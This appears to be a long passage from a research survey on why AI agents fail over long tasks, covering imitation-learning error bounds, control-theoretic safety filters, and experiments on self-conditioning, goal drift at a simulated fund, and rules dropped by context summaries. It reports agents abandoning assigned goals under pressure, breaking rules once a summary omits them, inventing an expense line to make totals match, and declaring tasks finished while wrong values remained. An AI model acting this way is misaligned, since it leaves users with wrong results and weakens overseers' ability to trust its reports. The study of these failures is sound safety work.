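| The demonstrations are complete runs of the tasks it will face | Doubtful for unfamiliar software or longer tasks |

The fourth condition fails whenever the expert uses information that the model lacks. In the expense claim, for example, a person who remembers the hotel receipt can correct the figure, but a policy that depends only on the summary cannot reliably copy that correction. Because of the last condition, the guarantee does not cover a 300-step task if the model learned from 50-step demonstrations. The result also does not apply to agents that learn by trial and error.

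The theorem removes one reason to expect long tasks to go badly, but it doesn't imply that interface agents will do well on them. For example, a model that departs from the expert in 30% of runs at every task length satisfies this kind of guarantee.

### Why continuous actions are different

The bounds so far count an action as correct only if it exactly matches the expert's. This makes sense for choosing a menu item. It is a little too strict for a click, since clicking a neighbouring pixel usually activates the same button, and the small difference then doesn't affect later steps.

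A robot's movements are continuous and have no such rounding. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that exact agreement with the expert is then out of reach. In its example, a learner estimates a function with bounded slope from n noiseless samples. The typical error can shrink to about 1/n, but the expected share of outputs that don't exactly match the function stays at 100%. With ε equal to 1, the bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster's group guarantee nothing. A developer can round all movements to a grid and require agreement on the grid, but this leaves a rounding error at every step. Whether such small errors fade or grow depends on the system's stability.

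The classical way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. The energy of a marble rolling to rest in a bowl is roughly such a function. The earlier definition of a stable run is similar but weaker, since it only requires that the expected distance from the goal never increases.

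Input-to-state stability covers disturbances that keep arriving. The effect of the starting point fades, and the state stays within a distance of the target that depends on the size of the disturbances. Incremental stability compares two copies of the same system instead of one copy and a target. If the copies start slightly apart and then receive the same commands, they draw together. Simchowitz and colleagues combine the two ideas and require that the gap between two copies after t steps be at most

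Cρ^t × (initial gap) + Σ Cρ^(t−k) × (difference between their commands at step k)

where C is at least 1 and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9, a difference in commands from 20 steps ago counts for only about an eighth of what it did at first.

A one-dimensional example shows why the multiplying factor matters so much. Let e be the distance from the intended path, let each step multiply the existing distance by a, and let the policy add a new error δ every time:

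e(t+1) = a × e(t) + δ

| Factor a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5δ | 9.9δ | 10δ |
| 1 | 10δ | 50δ | 100δ |
| 1.05 | 12.6δ | 209δ | 2,610δ |

With a = 0.9, the total error can never exceed δ/(1 − 0.9), or 10δ. If δ is a tenth of a millimetre, the robot is never more than a millimetre off. With a = 1.05, the robot is 26 centimetres off after 100 steps. After ten steps, the two errors differ by only a factor of about two, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

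This example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove the theorem, because it assumes a factor above 1. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such a factor can arise even in systems that don't seem to require one.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

The theorem makes strong assumptions, nearly all of which look favourable to the learner. The system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that small changes in the state lead to small, gradual changes in the action. The demonstrations contain no noise. However, the learner does not know how the system responds to commands, and it cannot practise or ask questions after receiving the demonstrations. Its policy must be smooth, use only the current state, and add no randomness except noise whose distribution is the same in every state.

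Under these assumptions, there are problems in which the error on the expert's situations is small but the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^T times that error, up to a ceiling. The result covers any learning method that returns such a policy, including offline reinforcement learning. This is a worst-case bound, so each method has some problem in the family where errors grow this way, but many ordinary tasks may not cause such growth.

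The central example in the proof is easy to follow with numbers. The state has two parts, x and y, and the learner chooses the commands u and v. It faces one of two systems without knowing which:

A: next x = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, next y = −0.3x + 0.6y + v

B: next x = −0.95x + 0.3y + u, next y = 0.6y + v

With no commands, both systems settle at zero. In A, x would grow by itself, but y pushes it back. If x is zero throughout the demonstrations, the expert applies u = −0.3y and v = 0 in both systems. The recordings are then identical, so a learner cannot tell from them which system produced them.

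The learner copies u = −0.3y. If a slip ever makes x different from zero, it also needs some response to x, so its full rule is u = kx − 0.3y for some number k. Under this rule

A: next x = (1.2 + k)x

B: next x = (−0.95 + k)x

By copying the expert, the learner cancels the influence of y that kept x under control in A. For x to shrink, k must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in A and between −0.05 and 1.95 in B, so no value works for both. The best compromise, k = −0.125, lets a slip grow by 7.5% per step in either system, or nearly 1,400-fold over 100 steps. The full proof adds a region where the expert's behaviour is too complicated to copy exactly, which causes the initial slip.

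A learner that did nothing would be stable here, but it would fail to imitate the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues saw something similar in simulation, where random commands produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and the random commands eventually did better than every learned policy they tried. The cloned policy's error in use also rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so choosing a version of the policy by its held-out error would have meant picking a worse one.

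There are several ways out of the theorem, since it fails when certain assumptions do:

- The policy may use more than the current state, react abruptly, or vary its randomness with the state. Any one of these is enough to break the construction. Diffusion policies, which generate a movement by gradually refining random noise, have randomness of this kind.
- The learner may know how the system responds, and can then discard policies that would make it unstable.
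- The demonstrations may be spread widely enough around the usual path to show the expert's response to slips. The error in use then exceeds the training error by a factor that grows in proportion to T, not exponentially.

The first way out is only partial. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors still grow exponentially for a broad class of smooth policies whose randomness depends on the state, though the ceiling is lower and the large errors come from rare events. If the system is unstable when left alone, as a balancing robot is, and its state has enough dimensions, the error can double at every step for any policy that learns only from the expert's demonstrations.

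### Action chunks and added noise

Two later theorems support methods based on these ways of avoiding growing errors. Both come from *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), which studies action chunks and noisy demonstrations. The first theorem covers chunks and assumes that the system is stable when left alone. If the chunks are long enough, the error over the whole run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's situations, and the constant does not depend on T.

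This removes the requirement that the policy react to the current state at every step. In the example with systems A and B, the damage came from repeatedly reacting to x in the wrong way. During a chunk the policy does not react to the state, so the system's own stability has time to shrink an error before the next prediction can enlarge it.

The chunks can be fairly short, because the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system. As a rough example, suppose each new prediction multiplies an existing deviation by 5, and each step the robot waits before predicting again multiplies it by 0.9. The deviation shrinks overall if the robot waits at least 16 steps between predictions. If each prediction multiplied the deviation by 50, the robot would need to wait 38 steps.

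The theorem's protection depends on how many movements the robot carries out before replanning, so a policy that predicts 50 movements and replans after the first gets none. Zhang and colleagues found the same in a simulated tool-hanging task, where carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate a great deal and the number of predicted movements mattered less. These policies received the full state, so the gain did not come from coping with hidden information, which is a common explanation for why chunking helps.

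Robot arms often meet the stability condition because of their low-level software. If the policy sets target positions and a fast controller moves the arm towards them, the effect of a small push fades without any help from the policy. Chunking worked very badly in the simulated runner HalfCheetah, which has no such controller. Even with a controller, manipulation tasks may not meet the condition, because the theorem needs the whole system to be stable, including the objects being handled, and nothing brings back a cup that has slid or tipped.

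The second theorem doesn't require the system to be stable when left alone, but it assumes a different way of collecting data. In half of the demonstrations, random noise disturbs each of the expert's commands on its way to the robot. The recording keeps the command the expert intended, so the learner gets correctly labeled examples of recovery. If the expert keeps the system stable and everything is smooth, the learner's error in use is at most proportional to T times its training error.

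Exploring with noise works even though most random deviations will never occur in use. According to the proof, this is because noise enters the system through the policy's commands, just as the policy's errors do. Noise therefore pushes the system furthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest, so the data cover those directions best. Errors grow slowly in the directions that noise hardly reaches.

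In HalfCheetah, learning from the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones failed badly at high noise levels. Using only noisy demonstrations also works poorly, because the noise moves the expert away from the normal path and the learner gets too little practice on it. Mixing noisy and noise-free demonstrations did about as well as DAgger in these simulations, without requiring the expert to label the learner's own mistakes.

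Smoothness is the weakest assumption for robots that handle objects, because forces change abruptly when a gripper touches something. Zhang and colleagues expect the results to extend to piecewise-smooth systems but do not prove this. They also caution that uniform noise may not suit very dexterous tasks.

### Treating the language model's error as a disturbance

These theorems concern policies that control movement directly. When a language model plans and other software moves the robot, control theorists can keep the proofs for that software and treat the model as a source of disturbances. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys this approach. In its scheme, the model sets parameters such as a target position or a speed limit every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller runs at millisecond intervals.

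Du and Chan write the model's output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. They assume that large errors are rare:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

Here ε is the size of an error instead of a rate, and the function β limits how often errors exceed that size. If the controller's commands change by at most L times any change in its settings, the model's error δ disturbs them by at most L‖δ‖. A controller with input-to-state stability then keeps the system's deviation within a bound that depends on this disturbance. In the one-dimensional example with a = 0.9, a disturbance of at most 2 millimetres causes a deviation of at most 2 centimetres.

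The other faults of a language model also have counterparts in control over unreliable networks. A slow answer acts as a delay, and a failed call acts as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its last setting. Engineers have methods for handling both, and for event-triggered control, in which the controller requests new information only when something has changed enough to need it. For example, a robot could call its planner when a cup is more than 2 centimetres from where the plan assumed, instead of every ten seconds. Fewer calls mean fewer chances for a bad answer, but the trigger has to measure the right thing, and the cup can move further while the model is computing.

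A safety filter checks each command before the robot carries it out and changes it if necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe region. One common rule allows h to fall by at most a fixed fraction of its current value per step. If h is the distance between a gripper and the table, starting at 10 centimetres, and the fraction is a tenth, the gripper can be no closer than 9 centimetres after one step and 8.1 after two. The gripper never hits the table, whatever the planner commands, as long as the measurements are right and the robot can always slow down in time.

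Such a filter prevents specified harms but does not ensure progress, since an arm that never moves passes every check. It also covers only what someone has written as a formula. For example, an expense-claim filter that blocks submission until the totals match would have allowed the invented line for 36.00 under "sundries".

Du and Chan call their stability argument "a design template, not a theorem". It assumes that β exists and that the designer has it. They say the field's central open problem is the lack of formal stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop. There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can supply β for a real model in open-ended work.

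Measuring a model's rate of large errors takes a lot of data. If the model makes no large error in N independent test calls, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N. To keep the chance of a large error under 1% across a run of 300 calls, the rate per call must be below about 1 in 30,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 90,000 test calls without a large error. An update to the model would require new tests.

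The test calls must also resemble the calls in real use, but they no longer do after the model's first error, for the reason Ross and Bagnell gave. Independence is also doubtful, because repeated attempts at the same METR task mostly succeed or fail together.

For many outputs, it isn't clear what ‖δ‖ means. An error in a target position can be measured in centimetres, but choosing the wrong cup, or deciding to make the totals agree, is an error with no obvious size. There may also be several good plans, and so no single θ* to measure from.

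The harness can bound the model's error by restricting which outputs it accepts. If it accepts only target positions on a shelf 30 centimetres wide, no accepted target can be wrong by more than 30 centimetres along the shelf. This may be enough to prove that the arm will not hit a person standing nearby, but it is far too loose to prove that the cup will end up in the right place.

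## Experiments on how a model's own history affects its next step

Imitation-learning theory predicts that a policy will perform worse once its own mistakes lead it into situations unlike those it was trained on. For a language model, much of the situation is text that the model wrote earlier in the run. Researchers can edit this text, let the model continue, and see how earlier mistakes affect the next step. The main experiments of this kind use only text, with no screen or robot.

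### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test only how well a model carries out a plan it is given. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so neither poor planning nor missing knowledge can cause a failure.

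Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, whereas the p^n model assumes it stays constant.

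A model's accuracy could fall over a long task because the context grows with every turn, and long contexts are known to reduce accuracy, or because the context fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any drop since turn 1 must come from the length of the context. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors are responsible, because the context length stays the same.

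Both effects appeared. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the second effect, self-conditioning, is more than an old mistake carried forward.

Larger models stayed more accurate over long histories, but size did not help when those histories contained errors. Given a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same ability lets a model pick up a format from a few examples, so a developer would not want to remove it entirely. *Feedback That Backfires* describes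 a related effect, in which agents built on small models repeat a call even though their history shows that it just failed.

### Thinking before answering

"Thinking" models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, to write out their reasoning before each answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models did not self-condition, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

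Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may weaken the model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way, and the context no longer includes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. They also noticed that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model can do this task without them because every word it has received is still in the context, so it can recompute the total. An agent filing an expense claim cannot recover an amount this way once the image of the hotel receipt has left the context.

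Reasoning also let models do more work in one answer. When asked to add up a list of words in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not handle more than six. These models are from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the gap between answering with and without reasoning is too large to be explained by the choice of models.

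Three other remedies did less well or have narrower uses:

- Telling the model to check its previous total before each answer helped Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled the context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
- Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved accuracy, and shorter windows did better. This works because the last total and the next word are all that a running sum needs.
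- Taking a majority vote over several answers gave only a small improvement.

Keeping a running sum is very different from a task like filing a claim, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These numbers are weak evidence because an agent may repeat a failed search either by copying its own history or because it can't generate a better alternative, and the annotated logs don't show which.

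### Errors that remain in the world

Nobody appears to have published the running-sum experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), uses Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, with thinking off. The model processes 400 ledger records and writes a record count on every line. It made no counting errors in 8,000 lines when its history was unaltered. When Serval added 10 to one count in the model's history, the model continued counting from the altered number in all 20 runs.

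Sinha and colleagues' measure would count every one of those later lines as correct, since the model adds one each time. Serval's result therefore shows that an old error persists, but gives little evidence about whether new errors become more likely. Persistence may be just as bad for a user. When each new message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The reminder came from a program that always had the right answer, and a real harness often lacks such a program.

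Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks whose state is saved outside the context. In the first task, the agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by finding the right value for each square. They took 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, stopped each one two-thirds of the way through, and had the two models continue from there with different versions of the history. For each run, the grid was the same under every version and still held the wrong value.

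| History given to the model | Share of the next unfinished squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong entry | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Original, plus a note with no information | 51% |
| Original, plus a note naming the mistake and the right value | 66% |

The second and fourth versions both contain the right value, but one worsened results and the other improved them. This is probably because the rewritten history shows the square as finished, so the model has no reason to return to it. Pakhomov and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a note from the user influences models more than their own past calls do. The models had only 24 further steps and used all of them in 71% of cases, most often with the rewritten history, so some of the difference may come from running out of steps.

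In the second task, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues varied both the model's history and the state of the apps. They paused runs just after a database change, kept or undid the change, and gave the model a message reporting success or failure.

| State of the database | Task success after a success message | Task success after a failure message |
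|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

The models did better when the message was true, whatever its content. Across eight models from four companies, the pattern was clear in six.

These experiments suggest that deleting errors from the context, the obvious remedy for self-conditioning, can hide mistakes that still need fixing outside it. Deletion is harmless in the running sum because nothing outside the context needs correcting. In the expense claim, however, changing 148.50 to 184.50 in the summary while the form still holds 148.50 would remove the only sign that the form needs correcting. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) similarly argues that clearing failed calls from the context also discards the diagnosis.

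The mismatch arose without tampering in the grid task. Agents declared 1,074 of the original runs finished, and in 393 of these the grid held a wrong value that a message had confirmed as saved. In AppWorld, however, Pakhomov and colleagues found that every reportedly successful change they checked had taken effect. These experiments do not measure self-conditioning in GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, because the number of errors in the history did not vary.

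### Goal drift at a simulated fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift in the goal itself, as opposed to errors, such as wrong sums, in pursuing the right goal. They had language models manage a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the model receives prices and messages and uses tools to buy and sell. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) sets a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies held. The stocks fall into two groups, one suited to each goal, so the trades show which goal the model is pursuing.

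The model faced four forms of pressure to change its goal, but no message told it to do so. News articles described the fund's troubles or its rivals' success, and stakeholders and employees sent emails complaining about the fund's direction. Unrelated technical questions served as distractions. Once a model had begun to drift, further articles praised the new strategy.

The main drift score compares a run without pressure to a run with it, so a model that puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the first and 60% in the second scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini over 30 steps. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the model's only goal and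 that it should ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a defensible reading of a loose instruction, since a human fund manager told to maximise profit would probably still pay attention to some emails about polluted groundwater.

A second setting removes some of this ambiguity. The model first pursues the other goal temporarily, for up to 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens). It has to notice when a stated condition is met, such as the fund reaching a certain size, and then return to its main goal. Ten more quarters follow, which takes the longest runs past 100,000 tokens. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though it sometimes failed to sell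 a few old ones.

Arike and colleagues then altered the first phase to find out why it had this effect:

- They replaced it with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly all cases, so distance from the system prompt explains little.
- They kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had done with meaningless text. Drift rose with the number of these examples, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier turns.
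- They swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase, and Sonnet bought some wrong stocks when it continued from GPT-4o mini's.

The first result is the most convincing. In the second test, a model that copies meaningless text cannot call its trading tools, so it gets the maximum score even though it has not adopted a different goal. Most of the correlations in that test, and most of the individual differences in the third, were not statistically significant. Still, copying one's earlier turns is close to Sinha and colleagues' explanation for self-conditioning, and it accounts for why models have difficulty switching goals. A model that repeats its early behaviour keeps pursuing the right goal under pressure if the goal stays the same, but after a switch it continues to pursue the old one.

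### Drift inherited from another model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted in 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini still did. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the problem disappeared within about a year.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps in which it had drifted. The system prompt still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Thinking models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the inherited history included a temporary goal that lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did.

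This may not all be goal drift. After the 32-step history, most of the models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly covers the whole budget. It could equally be an incomplete attempt at the right goal, and a more explicit prompt was enough to fix a similar fault in GPT-5-mini.

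In a clearer test by the same experimenters, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, after which they edited the system prompt to demand low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, so their own history outweighed the current instructions. The thinking version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched.

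A model's general tendency to obey the system prompt does not predict how well it will resist being misled by its own history. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the easiest to mislead through its history.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to rank insured patients above uninsured ones, against pressure to rank them by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choice of actions may explain the difference. The experiments are small, with ten random seeds for trading and five for the emergency room, and the 30-step history came from a single run of GPT-4o mini. The results still justify checking the history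 whenever a harness passes a task from a cheap model to a stronger one, because the stronger model's own record under pressure may not hold when it continues from another model's history.

### Rules lost in a summary

In the trading experiments, the original goal stays at the top of the context, but a harness that summarises old messages can remove an instruction completely. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026; not the Chen of the *Horizon Gap* survey) measured how often this leads an agent to break a rule.

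In each test session, the agent received a rule early on, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. After a long series of harmless tasks, the harness summarised the history, and the agent then received a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. The experiment covered nine rules and seven models, and a program checked whether the agent's final command would have broken the rule. With the full history in context, the violation rate was 0% for every model. After one round of summarising, it was 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When no rule had been stated, it was 47%.

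The violation rate depended almost entirely on whether the summary kept the rule. It was 0% when the rule was kept and 38% when it was not. Chen also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model's violation rate was 60% with the rule left out and 0% with it put back. It also never broke the rule in an uncondensed context of about 5,900 tokens. GLM-5.1's strong record came from the summaries it wrote itself. When given a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the rules 53% of the time.

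Summarising raised violations most for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for things a model tends to refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. A model cannot infer from its training that claims over 200 need a manager's approval. If that rule came in an email at step 3 and the summary at step 30 omits it, an agent that submits the claim without approval is acting reasonably on the information it has. This is drift in the record, although an observer who saw only the actions might well call it goal drift.

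Chen's summaries were very short, so the main violation rate is probably too high for many real systems. The rate was 28% with a 15-word limit and 7% with a 300-word limit. But a run of several hundred steps may need many summaries, and the rate rose from 0% to 78% over four successive rounds of summarising. An attacker who can add text that the agent reads can also get the summariser to drop a rule. The study has a single author, and the agents' commands were never carried out.

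Chen had the harness store each rule separately and insert it word for word after every summary. Pinning the rules in this way took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%. The agents also completed 99% of permitted requests, so pinning did not make them overcautious. Rules in the system prompt did not need pinning, because the harness did not summarise the system prompt. Pinning requires someone to identify and quote the rule, which is harder for an expectation the user never stated.

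### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. They measure it as the divergence between the probabilities that a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, assign to the next piece of text, given the same conversation. The measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. They describe its course from turn to turn as

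D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − correction

where g is the systematic change at a given level of divergence and the correction stands for measures such as reminding the model of its goal.

Suppose g(D) = 0.1 − 0.2D and the noise averages zero. Divergence rises when D is below 0.5 and falls when it is above, so it settles around 0.5. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.1 after one turn, 0.18 after two and about 0.45 after ten. With an average correction of 0.04 per turn, it settles around 0.3 instead, since 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.04 = 0.

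This is the one-dimensional example from control theory, with a = 0.8 and a new error of 0.1 per step. Divergence levels off because the chosen g reduces large values. With g(D) = 0.1 + 0.05D, a would be 1.05 and divergence would grow without limit. The recurrence can describe either outcome, so the case for bounded drift depends on the data.

Dongre and colleagues also state a bound on the distance between D(t) and its resting level D*:

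|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t |D(0) − D*| + (ε − average correction) / (1 − λ)

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and ε is the largest possible noise. The bound cannot hold in general, because in the example, with λ = 0.8, no noise and a correction of 0.04, the right-hand side approaches −0.2, and a distance can't be negative. Dongre and colleagues present the bound as an aid to interpretation, not a universal result, and the recurrence does not depend on it.

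The data come from two tasks. In one, three small or medium-sized open models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules on length and style, while new requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In the other, language models played customers of a shop or an airline. In both tasks, divergence fluctuated without a clear upward trend. Reminders at two points in the customer conversations lowered average divergence by 6 to 12%, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal rose from about 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

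Dongre and colleagues infer a restoring force by regressing each turn's change in divergence on its current level. The slopes are negative, as a restoring force would require, but pure noise also produces negative slopes. If divergence is an independent draw around a fixed average at every turn, a high value is usually followed by a lower one, and the expected slope is −1. Without reminders, the fitted slopes for GPT-4.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model are −0.96 and −1.05. For the smaller Llama model with reminders, the slope is −2.44, which, taken literally, would make each deviation change sign and grow by 44% per turn. Eight turns are too few to estimate such a slope well. The estimated resting level of the larger Llama model also rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, contrary to the general claim that reminders lower it.

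Divergence did not build up over these short conversations. But a constant level of divergence can just mean that two models word things differently while both follow their instructions. The trading runs and the repeated summaries show that behaviour can get considerably worse over longer runs.

Reminders can also cause errors. In all eight runs where Serval repeated the full rules of the ledger task before every record, Qwen3-8B began within 25 steps to misreport which records were duplicates. Inserting a block of irrelevant text before each record made the record count go wrong in all 20 runs. Inserting a list of the codes already seen, which was relevant and shorter, had the same effect.

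Bounded divergence is also little reassurance when actions are irreversible. An agent can correct a poor reply later in a conversation, but it can't take back a submitted claim. Suppose drift has levelled off and the agent has a steady 0.1% chance per step of doing something irreversible and wrong. Over 300 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 26%. If reminders cut the rate by 12%, the largest reduction in divergence in the customer task, the chance would still be 23%. Divergence is also a poor measure of harm, because most of it can come from harmless differences in wording, while a harmful error, such as entering 184.50 instead of 148.50, can change only a few characters.

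### From text to screens and robots

None of these agents worked from screenshots or controlled a robot. The broadest review of this literature, Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, does not fill this gap because it excludes robot manipulation.

Self-conditioning could be weaker or stronger in software interfaces than in text. A fresh screenshot at every step gives the model evidence that doesn't depend on its earlier output, which may help it break a bad pattern. But once the harness has replaced old screenshots with summaries, the history may consist mostly of the model's own words, which could strengthen self-conditioning.

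An experiment adapting the method of Pakhomov and colleagues could separate the effect of errors in an agent's history from the effect of the history's length. Researchers would run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose exact state they can save and restore, and save its state at steps 20, 100 and 300. They would then make altered versions of each saved state, some with different numbers of errors in the history but a correct screen, and others with an error on the screen but none in the history. The agent would continue several times from each version. Researchers would measure the final state of the software, since an agent can describe a form correctly but still leave it filled in incorrectly.

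Whether a robot's model can self-condition depends on what it receives as input. A VLA that receives only the current image and the instruction has no record of its own outputs, so it cannot self-condition in the sense used here. Its earlier mistakes affect its next action only through the positions of the cup and the arm. A VLA that also receives past frames, as π0.7 does, could in principle copy its own earlier movements, and a language-model planner with a written log of completed skills is subject to all the effects described above. Long reasoning, the remedy that worked best in text, is also harder to use on a robot that needs a new prediction every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

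To test how a model's history affects its next step, researchers need to vary the history and the scene separately. In a simulator, they can restore a scene exactly and swap in past frames or log entries from a failed attempt. With a physical robot, they can only return objects to their positions within a measured tolerance, and a difference of a few millimetres may change whether the next grasp succeeds. To attribute a failure to the history, they would need many repetitions and a comparison in which the history stays the same and only the scene varies by that tolerance.

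## What recorded runs of interface agents show

The controlled experiments isolate one cause at a time, but mostly in text tasks. Recorded runs of agents in real software involve many causes at once, so they are good evidence of where a run went wrong but weaker evidence of what caused the failure.

### Partial credit and finished work

The most detailed records come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a set of 108 tasks published in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. Agents work on a real desktop with copies of services such as email, a bank and a team chat. In some tasks, new messages arrive during the run, and in a few, the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

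A scoring program compares the final state of the software with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task, regardless of the order in which the agent reached them. A task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint that passes. A language model judges what a program cannot check, such as whether an email suits its context, and its judgments make up about 12% of the total score.

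The best set-up in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning and several actions per step, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score. The other 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks that the agent did not complete, on which it earned an average of 43% of the available credit. Failed runs were therefore not, on average, nearly complete.

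The two scores also show that checkpoints aren't independent. If each of 27 checkpoints passed with probability 0.548 regardless of the others, an agent would complete about one task in 11 million. Passes must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, which go well throughout, while others go badly. Tasks could differ in difficulty, or one early mistake could spoil many checkpoints, but the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

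Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. The zero for the longest tasks is less certain than the downward trend, because the 108 tasks are spread over several time bands and each band has few. If the longest band held ten tasks, a model with a true success rate of 10% would complete none of them about 35% of the time.

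The time a person needs for a task also predicts its difficulty for agents less well here than in the software tasks of Kwa and colleagues. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents (an average partial score above 0.7) and 44% were hard (below 0.3). Agents that work from occasional screenshots do not reliably close a moving pop-up or check an edited video, which people do almost without effort.

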